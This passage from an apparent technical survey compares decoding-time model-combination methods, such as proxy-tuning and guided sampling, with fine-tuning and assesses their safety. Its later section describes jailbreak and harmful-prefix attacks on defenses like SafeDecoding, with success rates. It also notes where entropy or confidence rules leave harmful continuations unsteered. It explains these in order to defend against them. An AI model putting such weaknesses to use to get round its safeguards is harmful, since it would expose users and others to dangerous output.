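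The table shows the 70-billion-parameter results used in that average, followed by a coding test from a separate experiment. In the instruction test, GPT-4 compared answers to 805 open-ended requests with an older OpenAI model's answers. The toxicity test gives the model a list of hateful sentences about a group of people and checks whether the model adds to it. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of which are easy to answer with a popular misconception.

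| Test (%) | Base 70B | Small expert alone | Combined 70B | Fine-tuned 70B | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| Maths word problems | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
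| Code, solved within ten attempts | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% |

The combined model nearly matches the fine-tuned one on instructions and equals it on toxicity, but it closes only about half the gap in maths and a third in code. The average includes 121% for written answers, which offsets part of the shortfall elsewhere. Capping that figure at 100% would lower the average to about 83%.

Much of the gap was easy to close, because a base model given a bare question often fails to answer it at all. By the same measure, the small chat model alone closes about 76% of the gap. A stricter measure starts from the small chat model's score and counts only what the large base model adds. The large base model added 5.5 of the 7.9 points that separate the small and large chat models on instructions, and 9 of the 28.8 points that separate them on maths.

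The combined model beat the directly tuned 70-billion-parameter chat model on written answers to TruthfulQA. Automatic classifiers rated 92.3% of its answers as true, against 85.8% for the chat model, and the two models' answers were almost equally informative. Liu and colleagues see this as a possible sign that combining models preserves knowledge better, but if so, the combined model should also have won on the multiple-choice version, where it trailed by nine points.

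The expert in the coding test was Code Llama 7B Python, which Meta made by further training Llama 2 7B on code. Adding a base model ten times its size raised its score by less than two points. On a second set of programming problems, the combination scored 50.6%, below the small expert's 53.6% and far below the fine-tuned 70B model's 67.6%.

Liu and colleagues also trained experts for single tasks. On trivia questions, the combination scored 62.7% and the directly tuned model scored 63.1%. On maths word problems, the scores were 53.9% and 67.9%. Trivia suits the method because the large model has already learned many of the facts, and the small expert only has to supply the answer format.

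### Emulated fine-tuning: facts and helpfulness

Mitchell and colleagues measured progress on the stricter scale, where the small fine-tuned model scores 0 and the large one scores 1. They tested three model families, with base models of up to 180 billion parameters, on 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and on 256 conversational requests. They used GPT-4 to check the answers for factual errors and estimate how likely they were to satisfy a critical user.

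Joining a large base model to a small tuned pair produced nearly 70% of the gain in factuality, but a smaller share of the gain in helpfulness. Joining a small base model to a large tuned pair mainly improved helpfulness. Factual knowledge therefore seems to depend mostly on the size of the base model, and helpfulness more on the size of the fine-tuned model. This could be a safety problem, because a combined model may have much of the large model's knowledge but only the small model's judgement about how to use it.

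The factuality scores are noisy. GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any error. When the researchers examined 30 disagreements themselves, they sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

In one experiment, Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then blended the two implicit rewards in different proportions. Using the blend to steer a 70-billion-parameter base model instead of a 7-billion-parameter one improved the trade-off between helpfulness and harm. They did not fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on the same data, so the experiment does not show how close the combination came to direct training.

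### Guides trained by reinforcement learning

Developers now teach models much of their reasoning skill through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the ratio rule can transfer this skill. The team steered the base model Qwen2.5 32B with smaller models from the same family that had been trained this way, each paired with its version from before that training. The baseline was a 32-billion-parameter model trained directly by reinforcement learning, taken from the same public collection as the smaller trained models. The last column shows the average share of the gap closed across six maths tests.

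| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 32B | 68.6% | 3.3% | 0% |
| With 1.5B guide | 73.7% | 12.5% | 27% |
| With 7B guide | 79.0% | 16.4% | 63% |
| With 14B guide | 80.7% | 18.3% | 85% |
| Directly trained 32B | 81.3% | 27.6% | 100% |

Reasoning skill can therefore transfer well, but only from a fairly large guide. The 14-billion-parameter guide alone would close about 65% of the gap, so the large base model contributed to the result. The largest remaining gap was on the AIME competition, the hardest test. Two details complicate the comparison. The smallest guide ran with a different prompt from the one used in its training, which probably weakened it. The base model's scores come from always choosing the most probable token, while the other scores are averages over 32 random samples.

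In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) used their method, ThinkLogit, to steer Qwen2.5 32B with a much smaller guide. The guide was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Over six tests of maths, science and code, the base model averaged 35.0%, the guide 33.1% and the combination 42.5%. The combination beat both models on every test.

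The combination still scored far below fine-tuned models of the same size. A model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples of long reasoning averaged 51.7%, and ThinkLogit closed 45% of the gap between the unguided model and that one. A model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples averaged 60.2%, and ThinkLogit closed 30% of that larger gap. The second comparison is fairer because the guide had learned from the same kind and quantity of data.

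Zhang and colleagues then trained the guide further on 10,000 pairs of answers to maths problems. In each pair, either the large model or the guide was right, but not both. This training raised the combined average to 43.5% but lowered the code score from 54.1% to 52.4%. They attribute the difference to the data, which contained only maths.

They also tried 1.5-billion-parameter guides trained by reinforcement learning, which added 1.7 to 2.9 points on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. Each exam has 30 problems, so the gain was less than one problem per exam. The comparison did not include a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the same reinforcement learning. *ProxyThinker* (2025) extends the idea to models that answer questions about images. In one example, a small trained guide led a larger model to reconsider its reasoning and choose the correct option.

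These tests consist of single questions, but developers increasingly use models as agents that use software tools to carry out long tasks. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues list planning and tool use among the abilities they had not tested. An agent's mistakes can build on one another, so a modest shortfall on single questions could become large over a task with many steps.

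### Different token lists and image models

Most of these experiments combined models that share a token vocabulary. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the need for a shared vocabulary in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* by combining models byte by byte. They added up the probabilities of all tokens that would produce the same next byte.

They steered Llama 3.1 8B with the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo 2 1B, a small model from another developer:

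| Test | Base 8B | Small expert | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, win rate | 0.9% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Maths word problems | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
| General knowledge exam | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |

The exam is multiple choice with four options, so the base model barely beat guessing. It probably had the knowledge to answer many of the questions but could not work through them in the required format, which the small expert supplied. On open-ended instructions, the combination did no better than the expert alone, which fits Mitchell and colleagues' finding that helpfulness depends heavily on the size of the tuned model. Hayase and colleagues did not include a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, so although the combination beat both components on the exam, the results don't show how much of the benefit of direct tuning it captured.

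The same approach works for images. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and Gong, 2026) applies a form of the ratio rule to flow models, which work much like diffusion models but follow a predicted velocity instead of a score. It takes the velocity of a small tuned model, subtracts that of its untuned version, and adds the difference to the velocity of a larger model.

Guiding the 8-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a pair of 2.5-billion-parameter models raised its score on a composition test (object counts, colours and positions) from 0.68 to 0.90. The small tuned model, which had been trained for this task, scored slightly higher on its own, at 0.93. When the small model was tuned on human preferences instead, the combination slightly outscored it. Xie and colleagues did not compare the combinations with a large model tuned directly. Most scores rose and then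 fell as guidance grew stronger, usually peaking at strengths between 2 and 4 for preference and composition.

### Why refusals transfer more easily than skill

Fine-tuning leaves most of a model's token choices unchanged. Liu and colleagues found that proxy-tuning changed the base model's most probable token at 13.5% of positions in maths problems, 17.3% in answers to instructions, 18.0% in TruthfulQA and 24.6% in the toxicity test. Reinforcement learning changed even fewer choices. Ouyang and colleagues took 50 maths solutions by a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way and fed them to its base version one token at a time. The base model's first choice matched more than 95% of the tokens. The mismatches were mainly at points where the trained model began to check its work, backtrack or try another approach.

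A small guide can therefore have a large effect by changing a few tokens, provided they are the right ones. For refusals, this is often easy. A 7-billion-parameter chat model can identify a list of sentences as hateful and decline in stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", which was among the expressions that proxy-tuning promoted most. A large model would probably learn much the same behaviour from fine-tuning, which is close to the condition under which the ratio rule reproduces a fine-tuned model exactly.

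In maths, guidance may matter most after an error that the guide is too weak to detect. Proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left side of an equation, where the model sets up a calculation, and by 0.056 on the right side, which has only one correct answer. The guide therefore influenced how the model approached a problem more than it influenced the arithmetic.

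This helps explain why results for skill vary so much. If the large base model already has a skill but seldom uses it, changing a few tokens can be enough to make the model use it. The maths results for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 fit this explanation. Code Llama, by contrast, had learned a great deal about programming from further training. The ratio between two small models can transfer only what the small model learned, not what a model ten times larger would have learned from the same training.

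Refusal may also be harder to transfer than these tests suggest. The toxicity test covers only open hatred, which takes little knowledge to recognise. A small guide may lack the expertise to judge whether a technical question about chemistry is dangerous.

### Steering only the decisive tokens

Since so few tokens change, intervening at selected positions may be enough. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered only where the base model's next-token distribution had high entropy, meaning that probability was spread over many tokens. They trained a value model to score partial responses, as in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, and used it instead of an expert and anti-expert to reweight the base model's most likely tokens.

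Entropy was a better guide to which tokens to steer than a token's position, the network's attention patterns or random choice. With 20% to 40% of tokens steered, Qwen3 base models of up to 4 billion parameters matched the developers' instruction-tuned versions on most tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, and sometimes scored higher. Steering every token gave no added benefit and sometimes lowered the scores. Llama 3 base models matched their tuned versions on harmlessness but not on helpfulness or honesty. Hu and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the base models being less fluent.

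The scoring may favour the steered models, because Hu and colleagues trained the value model on scores from one reward model and graded the responses with another from the same series. The instruction-tuned models had not been optimised for anything so similar to the grading model's scores. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade some of the results, and it ranked the sampling-time methods similarly.

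The entropy rule also has a safety weakness. If the base model is confident about a harmful continuation, its entropy is low and the sampler would not intervene. Harmful prompts in the tests tended to produce high entropy and therefore more steering, but other harmful prompts might not.

Choosing which tokens to steer based on their position is less reliable. Proxy-tuning changed the earliest tokens most often, but Liu and colleagues found that steering only the first few was of limited use because the base model tended to fall back into endless repetition. In the earlier version of ThinkLogit, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that guidance from the first token caused repetition, and that leaving the first 100 tokens unguided gave the best results. A combination meant for safety would need to start steering sooner than that to produce a refusal.

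### What combination costs to run

With an expert and an anti-expert, generating each token requires running three models instead of one. In tests by Liu and colleagues, proxy-tuning took about 2.4 times as long as the fine-tuned model at 13 billion parameters and about 1.5 times as long at 70 billion, where a 512-token response took 88 seconds instead of 56. The three models ran one after another in these tests. A trial version that ran them in parallel was about as fast as the fine-tuned model, but needed three processors instead of one.

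The extra memory depends on the relative sizes of the models. Two 7-billion-parameter models add 20% to the parameter count of a 70-billion model but more than double that of a 13-billion one. ThinkLogit's two small models added about 10% to the parameter count and reduced speed by roughly 25%. The 14-billion guide that closed 85% of the maths gap also needs its untrained version, which brings the total to 60 billion parameters, almost twice as many as the fine-tuned model has. Larger guides give better results but remove much of the saving.

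Speculative decoding recovers some of the lost speed. Mitchell and colleagues adapted it to emulated fine-tuning as follows:

1. The small tuned model drafts a block of several tokens.
2. The large and small base models each process the whole block in a single pass.
3. The sampler computes the combined distribution at every position and keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from what the combination would have chosen.
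4. It replaces that token with the combination's choice, and the small model drafts the next block.

Drafting does not change the text that combined sampling produces. With the small tuned model drafting blocks of eight tokens, Llama 2 70B steered by the 7-billion-parameter pair sped up from about 6 tokens per second to between 14 and 15. The fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model generated 9.3 tokens per second without drafting, though it could use drafting too. The speed-up depends on the small tuned model's tokens matching the combination's at most positions.

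Proxy-tuning is also harder to test on closed models. OpenAI's interface showed Liu and colleagues only GPT-3.5's five most likely tokens and did not let them continue a partial response, so they could test only one-token answers to multiple-choice questions about recent news. Accuracy on these rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

Fine-tuning is mostly a one-time expense, while the extra passes add to the cost of every response. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a heavily used service with one fixed objective could fine-tune the large model to reproduce the guided behaviour. Combining models makes more economic sense for a lightly used service, or for one that needs many versions of the same base model.

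### What average scores miss

Both 70-billion-parameter models scored 0.0% on toxicity, but the test had only 2,800 prompts, so a single toxic response would still round to 0.0%. Even if a model gave no toxic responses, its true failure rate on similar prompts could be as high as 0.1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). If one model failed once in 5,000 prompts and the other once in 500,000, both would probably score 0.0%.

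The test also used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so gives one response per prompt. This can hide unsafe responses that random sampling would produce fairly often. In the earlier three-token example, the sum rule gives "Sure" a probability of 30%, but with greedy decoding the response would always begin with "Sorry".

Average quality scores can also hide rare failures. The reward scores that Hu and colleagues report could improve even if a few responses became much more dangerous, as long as enough others became better. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 100,000 ordinary requests, researchers would need about 300,000 randomly sampled responses with no failures. They would also need a way of judging responses that almost never misses a failure.

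## Experiments: distribution shift and guides out of their depth

A safety expert's probabilities are most reliable on texts like those in its training data, but a combined model can expose it to other kinds of text in three ways. Users may send prompts unlike any in that data. The base model may write partial responses that the expert would never write itself, and the expert must then predict the next token. The large base model may also write about a subject that the small expert never learned.

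The benchmark comparisons in the previous section mix these kinds of distribution shift, so any of them could cause a shortfall like proxy-tuning's on maths and code. Each has a different remedy. Broader training data helps with unfamiliar prompts, training on text that the combined model writes helps with unfamiliar partial responses, and a gap in ability probably calls for a larger expert.

### How errors build up along a text

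The standard account of how unfamiliar partial texts arise comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying a teacher's recorded actions. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this account to language models. A student model trained on a teacher's texts learns to continue openings that the teacher would write. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would not have made, it has to continue from a text unlike its training data, where another mistake is more likely.

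Suppose the student gets one token in 1,000 wrong on familiar text, but gets every token wrong after its first error. It will then average about 5 wrong tokens in a 100-token response and 19 in a 200-token response, so doubling the length almost quadruples the errors. If it recovered immediately from every error, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. Real models fall between these extremes.

Reinforcement learning reduces this problem because the model trains on its own responses, including its mistakes and what follows them. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of example responses and DPO on responses from other models don't provide this protection, because the model isn't training on its own samples.

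A safety expert may also have been trained with reinforcement learning, but on its own responses. If it almost always responded to harmful requests by opening with "Sorry", it saw hardly any responses in training that began with three sentences of instructions for carrying out the request. If the base model writes three such sentences, the expert's training gives little reason to trust its next prediction.

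Liao and colleagues found a similar problem, which they call the "prefix trap", when a student writes the text and is trained to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. The student's own text is the most relevant for training, but the teacher's probabilities become less reliable as that text drifts from what the teacher would write. In their maths experiments, when the teacher was much stronger than the student, training on the teacher's recorded texts with extra weight on early steps worked better than training on the student's own texts. On search tasks, where the teacher stayed reliable, the two approaches did about equally well.

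This choice isn't available in a combined model, because the expert must predict from whatever text the sampler has produced so far. The evidence is only an analogy, since these tasks involved tools and several rounds of interaction, not safety. But a safety expert is usually smaller than the base model, whereas a teacher in distillation is usually larger than its student, so the expert's predictions on unfamiliar text are probably worse.

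### Scoring a text before it is finished

Some methods guide the base model with a reward model instead of an expert's probabilities. ARGS (2024) appends each candidate token to the text so far, scores the result with the reward model, and adds that score to the token's log-probability under the base model. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a reward model's scores for partial text can be arbitrary. Reward models usually learn from pairs of finished responses, and the training loss only requires the preferred response to score higher. Two reward models can therefore give the same scores to every finished response but completely different scores to partial ones. At the extreme, a reward model could score every partial text zero and give only the finished text its proper reward. It would fit the training data perfectly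 but have no influence on the sampler until the last token.

Rashid and colleagues instead trained a reward model on openings as well as full responses, treating each opening of a preferred response as preferred. On three datasets, guidance from this model did better than ARGS and controlled decoding, and about as well as fine-tuning with PPO or DPO. But they proved that the resulting sampler does not match any single fine-tuned model, because the reward model implies a different optimum for each length of opening.

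Like the ratio rule's corrections, these scores can mislead because they depend on how responses in the preference data ended, not on how the base model would finish the text.

The guide in *GenARM* is a language model whose reward for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to the response's tokens. Training on ordinary preference pairs raises this sum for the preferred response relative to the rejected one and gives each token its own score. After training on harmlessness data, the guide scored "respect" and "kind" high in one answer about handling disagreement, and "ignore" and "cruel" low in another. The sampler multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the guide's probability raised to the power 1/β. This matched DPO in tests. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) keep the same form of reward while balancing several objectives.

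This design removes the arbitrariness, at least with unlimited data. A language model's probability for an opening is the sum of its probabilities for all texts that begin that way, so the scores of finished texts determine the scores of unfinished ones. But the sum still doesn't account for how likely the base model is to write each ending.

### Controlled decoding on Llama 3

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, could not improve Llama 3 8B Instruct with controlled decoding, even though the value network learns from the base model's own responses and the partial texts it scores should therefore resemble its training data. They sampled 10 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, scored them with a public reward model and trained the value network on the results. On 1,000 test prompts, the average reward fell quickly as guidance grew stronger. With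 a second reward model, the best setting raised the average by only 0.06, which they considered indistinguishable from noise. Doubling the training data and trying other learning rates and network designs did not help.

The same procedure raised Qwen3 8B's average reward from 2.76 to 3.09. ARGS also raised Llama's average, from −0.24 to 1.87, although it relies on a reward model designed for finished texts. This version adds an end-of-text marker after each candidate token, which makes the partial text look more like a finished one. The theorem of Rashid and colleagues shows what can go wrong when such a reward model scores partial texts, but the scores can still be useful in practice.

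Wang and colleagues suspect that Llama's responses to the test prompts differed too much from its responses to the training prompts for the value network to generalise. They did not test this explanation directly.

Results on unfamiliar prompts were better with Qwen3 8B. A value network trained on responses to Reddit questions guided the model on two other sets of prompts, one consisting of malicious questions. The paper's method, which reshapes the reward and limits its range, earned a higher average reward on both sets than the comparison methods. But the same reward model produced both the training scores and the test scores, so the test does not establish that the responses were safer.

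### Why a stronger push can lower true quality

Even a guide that is accurate on most of the base model's responses can fail once guidance moves the output towards rare ones. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a limit that depends on two quantities. The first, ε, is the guide's typical error (the root mean square) over responses that the base model writes. The second is the coverage coefficient C, which measures how far a desired distribution T is from the base model B:

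C = average of T(y)/B(y) over T's responses

C equals 1 when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when T favours responses that the base model seldom writes. If the base model refuses a request 1% of the time and T always refuses in the same style, C is 100. For any method and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a task on which the method's true quality falls short of T's by at least

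Shortfall ≥ ¼ · √C · ε

For C = 100, this is 2.5 times the guide's typical error. If the base model refuses only once in 10,000 responses, it is 25 times that error. This happens because ε is an average over the base model's responses, so a large mistake about a rare response barely changes ε. Safety combinations often depend on refusals, which base models seldom produce.

This is a worst case, and it applies equally to fine-tuning the same base model with the same imperfect reward. Developers who fine-tune can collect new ratings of the tuned model's outputs and correct the reward. An operator could likewise retrain an expert on new ratings of the combined model's outputs, but would lose some of the savings that make combination attractive.

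In best-of-N sampling, over-optimising a score can lower true quality. Suppose one in 1,000 of the base model's responses is harmful but scores higher than every good response. Choosing the highest-scoring of 10 responses returns a harmful one 1% of the time, choosing from 1,000 does so 63% of the time, and choosing from 10,000 almost always does. Huang and colleagues observed a similar effect on school maths problems with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. Picking the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers lowered accuracy by 5.6% with a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, but raised it by 13.1% with one of 7 billion.

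Token-level guidance can fail in the same way. When Wang and colleagues increased the strength of ARGS on Qwen3 8B, the average reward kept rising, but at high strength GPT-4 rated the guided responses as good as or better than the unguided ones less than 40% of the time. Limiting each token's score to 2 prevented this decline.

Huang and colleagues also designed a sampler that weights each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, whereas the optimum of preference training uses an exponential weight. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the exponential weight can multiply a response's probability by as much as 22,000, and the proportional weight by at most 11. With the weak reward model that had hurt best-of-N, the new sampler left accuracy roughly unchanged. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the exponential formula can fall short of the best achievable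 guarantee no matter how β is set. Emulated fine-tuning and decoding-time realignment both derive from that formula, so they share this weakness with the fine-tuned models they approximate.

### When guidance makes the base model worse

The choice of guide can matter a lot, even among models of similar size. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested guides of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on base models of 8 to 9 billion, using a simple method called Nudging. The base model writes alone as long as its most probable token has a probability of at least 0.4. When the probability is lower, the guide's most probable token is used instead. The table shows two of the six tests for Llama 3.1 8B.

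| Model | Maths word problems | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 11% | 58% |
| With Qwen3 1.7B | 27% | 48% |
| With Gemma 3 1B | 59% | 45% |
| With Llama 3.2 1B | 58% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned version | 87% | 67% |

All three guides improved the maths score, but two of them helped about three times as much as the third. All three lowered the TruthfulQA score. The guides scored between 46% and 50% on that test by themselves, so they lowered the more truthful base model's score towards their own. Each figure comes from only 100 questions, so the losses on TruthfulQA could partly be chance, but the differences between guides on maths are too large for that.

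The Qwen guide failed on all six tests with the Qwen base model, so sharing a model family did not guarantee success. How often the guide's suggestion was among the base model's 50 most likely tokens also made little difference.

The guide's intervention rate was a better warning sign. Pairs with higher rates tended to score lower, and the correlation was statistically significant on three tests. Results were generally poor when the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens. Gan and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors, in which a bad token from the guide makes the base model uncertain again and triggers more bad suggestions. The correlation might also arise because a base model that is bad at a task is both uncertain and often wrong. But with the same Llama base model on maths, the Qwen guide supplied about 22% of the tokens and the more successful Gemma guide about 15%,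 which fits the compounding-error explanation better.

Intervening less did not solve the problem. When Gan and colleagues stopped all guidance after it reached 15% of tokens, maths accuracy fell by 2 to 9 percentage points in the four model pairs they tested. Heavy intervention is more useful as a warning, because an operator can measure on a small sample how often the guide intervenes before using a pair.

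Gan and colleagues' method, BlendIn, averages the two models' probabilities at positions where the base model is uncertain. This is the sum rule with a weight that changes from token to token. The guide's weight is roughly its top probability divided by the sum of both models' top probabilities. In tests with 100 questions, BlendIn beat Nudging by up to 5 percentage points. On full test sets, the gain was between 0 and 2 points, within the margin of error. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind cannot yet fully replace fine-tuning.

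The safety results are hard to interpret. On XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting excessive refusals, Llama with the Qwen guide scored 3% on the 100-prompt sample and 52% on the full set, a difference too large to be due to chance.

### Intervening only when the guide is certain

Like steering by entropy, nudging never intervenes when the base model is confident about a harmful continuation. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, looked at the guide's uncertainty instead. Their guide has just 4 million parameters and accepts or rejects each token proposed by a base model of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Its probabilities were close to fifty-fifty on most tokens, for both ordinary and harmful requests, so a sampler that consults it at every token is often acting on a very uncertain judgment.

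The TUSA method multiplies a measure of how far the guide's probabilities are from fifty-fifty by a measure of how rare the proposed token is in ordinary documents. The guide can intervene only when the result is high compared with the product's recent average. About half of the tokens get no guidance.

An automatic judge compared TUSA with constant guidance on five base models and three sets of safety prompts. TUSA won on overall preference in 14 of the 15 comparisons. But the overall score is roughly the average of helpfulness and harmlessness, so selective guidance can raise it while making responses less safe. With the three Mistral models, harmlessness fell in eight of nine comparisons. In the worst case, TUSA lost by 19.6 percentage points on harmlessness but won by 28.9 on helpfulness, for an overall gain of 4.7. With the two Llama models, harmlessness improved in five of six comparisons.

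The guide's certainty was not very useful by itself. When Zhu and colleagues removed the measure of word rarity, the improvement over constant guidance was at most 4.5 points, compared with 4.5 to 11 points for the full method. But using word rarity has risks too, because it directs attention to words like "trafficking" and "atomic", while a common word such as "not" can also determine whether a response is dangerous.

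### Confidently wrong guides

Weighting a guide by its confidence assumes that it is usually right when it is confident. Suppose the base model gives the right token a probability of 0.35 and a wrong one 0.1, while the guide gives them 0.01 and 0.95. Because the guide is confident, BlendIn would give it a weight of about 0.74, which raises the wrong token's probability to about 0.73 and lowers the right one's to about 0.1.

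Gan and colleagues also tried a stricter filter, which accepted the guide's token only if the guide was more confident than the base model and the token was among the base model's likely choices. Maths accuracy fell from 58% to 45% with Llama as both guide and base model, and from 66% to 41% with Gemma in both roles. The experiment did not test the two conditions separately, but its results do not support using the guide's confidence to decide when to accept its tokens.

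For safety, the most worrying case is a harmful technical request that a small expert confidently mistakes for homework. Calibrating the expert's confidence on familiar questions might not correct this. An anti-expert that makes the same mistake does not help either, because the ratio rule then leaves the base model's answer unchanged.

When the expert is uncertain, the sampler needs a fallback. TUSA uses the base model, which is reasonable for maths because the base model is larger and often more capable. But when a request may be harmful, this leaves the decision to a model with no refusal training. Consensus sampling would abstain instead, though it would also abstain on some ordinary requests. Neither fallback helps when the expert is confidently wrong, and an attacker can search for prompts that cause this.

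## Adversarial tests: safety under attack

An attacker can search for prompts the developers never tested, so a defence has to work on inputs designed to break it. Researchers measure this with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer.

In 2024 and 2025, four teams ran adversarial tests on defences that use other models to adjust the next-token probabilities of a large model, called the target model. Most of the target models had some safety training, and none was a base model trained only to predict text. The results are therefore stronger evidence about whether these defences can reinforce safety training than about whether they can replace it.

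### Steering only the first two tokens

When a jailbreak makes "Sure" the most likely first token of a chat model's response, tokens such as "Sorry" usually remain among the top candidates. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, used this to restore refusals with a small intervention. They made the expert by fine-tuning a copy of the target on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests, which took less than a minute. If M(x) is the target's probability for a token and E(x) is the expert's, the sampler works as follows:

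1. Go down both models' rankings of likely tokens until the two lists share at least five. Only the shared tokens remain candidates.
2. Score each candidate as M(x) + 3 · (E(x) − M(x)), and choose the token with the highest score.
3. Do this for the first two tokens, then let the target write the rest alone.

The score uses a sum rule that extrapolates past the expert, weighting the expert's probabilities by 3 and the target's by −2. If the only possible responses are to comply or refuse, and the target is certain to comply, the sampler refuses whenever the expert gives refusal a probability above about 17%.

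Xu and colleagues tested five 7-billion-parameter models against six kinds of jailbreak. The jailbreaks came from automated searches, a second language model that rewrote the request, and stock templates. The table shows results averaged over all six kinds.

| Target | Success before | Success after | Most successful attack after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 83% | 4% | 9% |
| Llama 2 chat | 10% | 1% | 4% |
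| Guanaco | 85% | 9% | 18% |
| Falcon | 82% | 6% | 12% |
| Dolphin | 92% | 56% | 100% |

The defence reduced quality and speed only slightly. On MT-Bench, a test of instruction following scored out of 10, Vicuna fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2 from 6.38 to 6.07. Generation took 3% to 7% longer. Vicuna's expert scored only 3.46 when used alone because it refused many harmless requests. It was also slightly easier to jailbreak than the combination.

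The success rates probably overstate the protection. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as failed if the response contained a stock refusal phrase, so a response that refused at first and then complied would count as safe. They report that 31 of 250 responses did this. With Guanaco, one attack succeeded only 2% of the time by this measure, but GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the same responses 2.54 on average, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful).

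Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, challenged this design more directly by starting the response with harmful text and having the model continue it. With 20 tokens of such text, Vicuna complied 68.8% of the time both with and without SafeDecoding. For Llama 2 7B, the rate was 34.2% without the defence and 34.6% with it. Training an expert to open with a refusal apparently helps little once the response is past its opening.

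### Guidance that lasts longer

Wang, Zhu and Cheng wanted a large model to recover even when its response begins harmfully. They fine-tuned TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to break off harmful responses partway through, then used it as the expert for much larger target models. The small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them, as in the speculative decoding described earlier. The sampler tracks the match ratio, the share of drafted tokens it accepts in each block of seven. A low ratio suggests a harmful request, because the two models tend to agree on harmless requests but less often on harmful ones.

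When the ratio is high, the sampler uses a scoring formula like SafeDecoding's, with a weight of 0.3 on the expert (0.45 for Vicuna). It chooses from tokens that both models rank highly, or from the target's own list if the shared list contains none of the target's top choices. When the ratio is low, the weight rises to 0.8 (2 for Vicuna) and the candidates are the top ten tokens of either model, so the sampler can produce a refusal even if the target gives it almost no probability.

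The table shows attack success when the response already begins with 20 tokens of harmful text. The last column covers targets that the team fine-tuned directly to recover from such beginnings.

| Target | No defence | With small expert | Fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4% | 5.5% | not tested |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.8% | 10.3% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8% | 5.9% | 1.5% |

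The combination performed nearly as well as direct fine-tuning on the Llama models and better on Vicuna. But against three ordinary kinds of jailbreak, Vicuna with the small expert failed 8% to 18% of the time, compared with at most 2% for the fine-tuned version. Wang, Zhu and Cheng suggest this is because TinyLlama and Vicuna differ too much in conversational style.

Steering lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score on maths word problems from 32.3% to 26.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 81.8% to 75.2% with the small expert and to 10.3% with direct fine-tuning. The drop after direct fine-tuning is so large that it suggests a poor training run, so it is weak evidence that fine-tuning for safety must damage mathematical ability. The combined models took 8% to 29% less time per token than the targets alone.

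The tests always took the highest-scoring token. With random sampling, a weight of 0.8 on the expert would leave a compliant token with at least a fifth of its original probability before rescaling. This is the general weakness of the sum rule.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, used the ratio rule instead, with an expert and anti-expert of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The guidance strength changes at each token:

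Strength at token t = 10 · (1 − e^(−10d)) · e^(−0.05(t−1))

Here *d* is the sum of the differences between the two small models' probabilities on a list of telltale tokens such as "sorry", "cannot" and "Sure". At the first token, the strength is about 9.9 if *d* is 0.5 and 0.95 if *d* is 0.01, so harmless requests get much less guidance. The last factor makes the guidance fade, so the strength cannot exceed 0.86 by token 50 or 0.07 by token 100.

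### Targets without safety training

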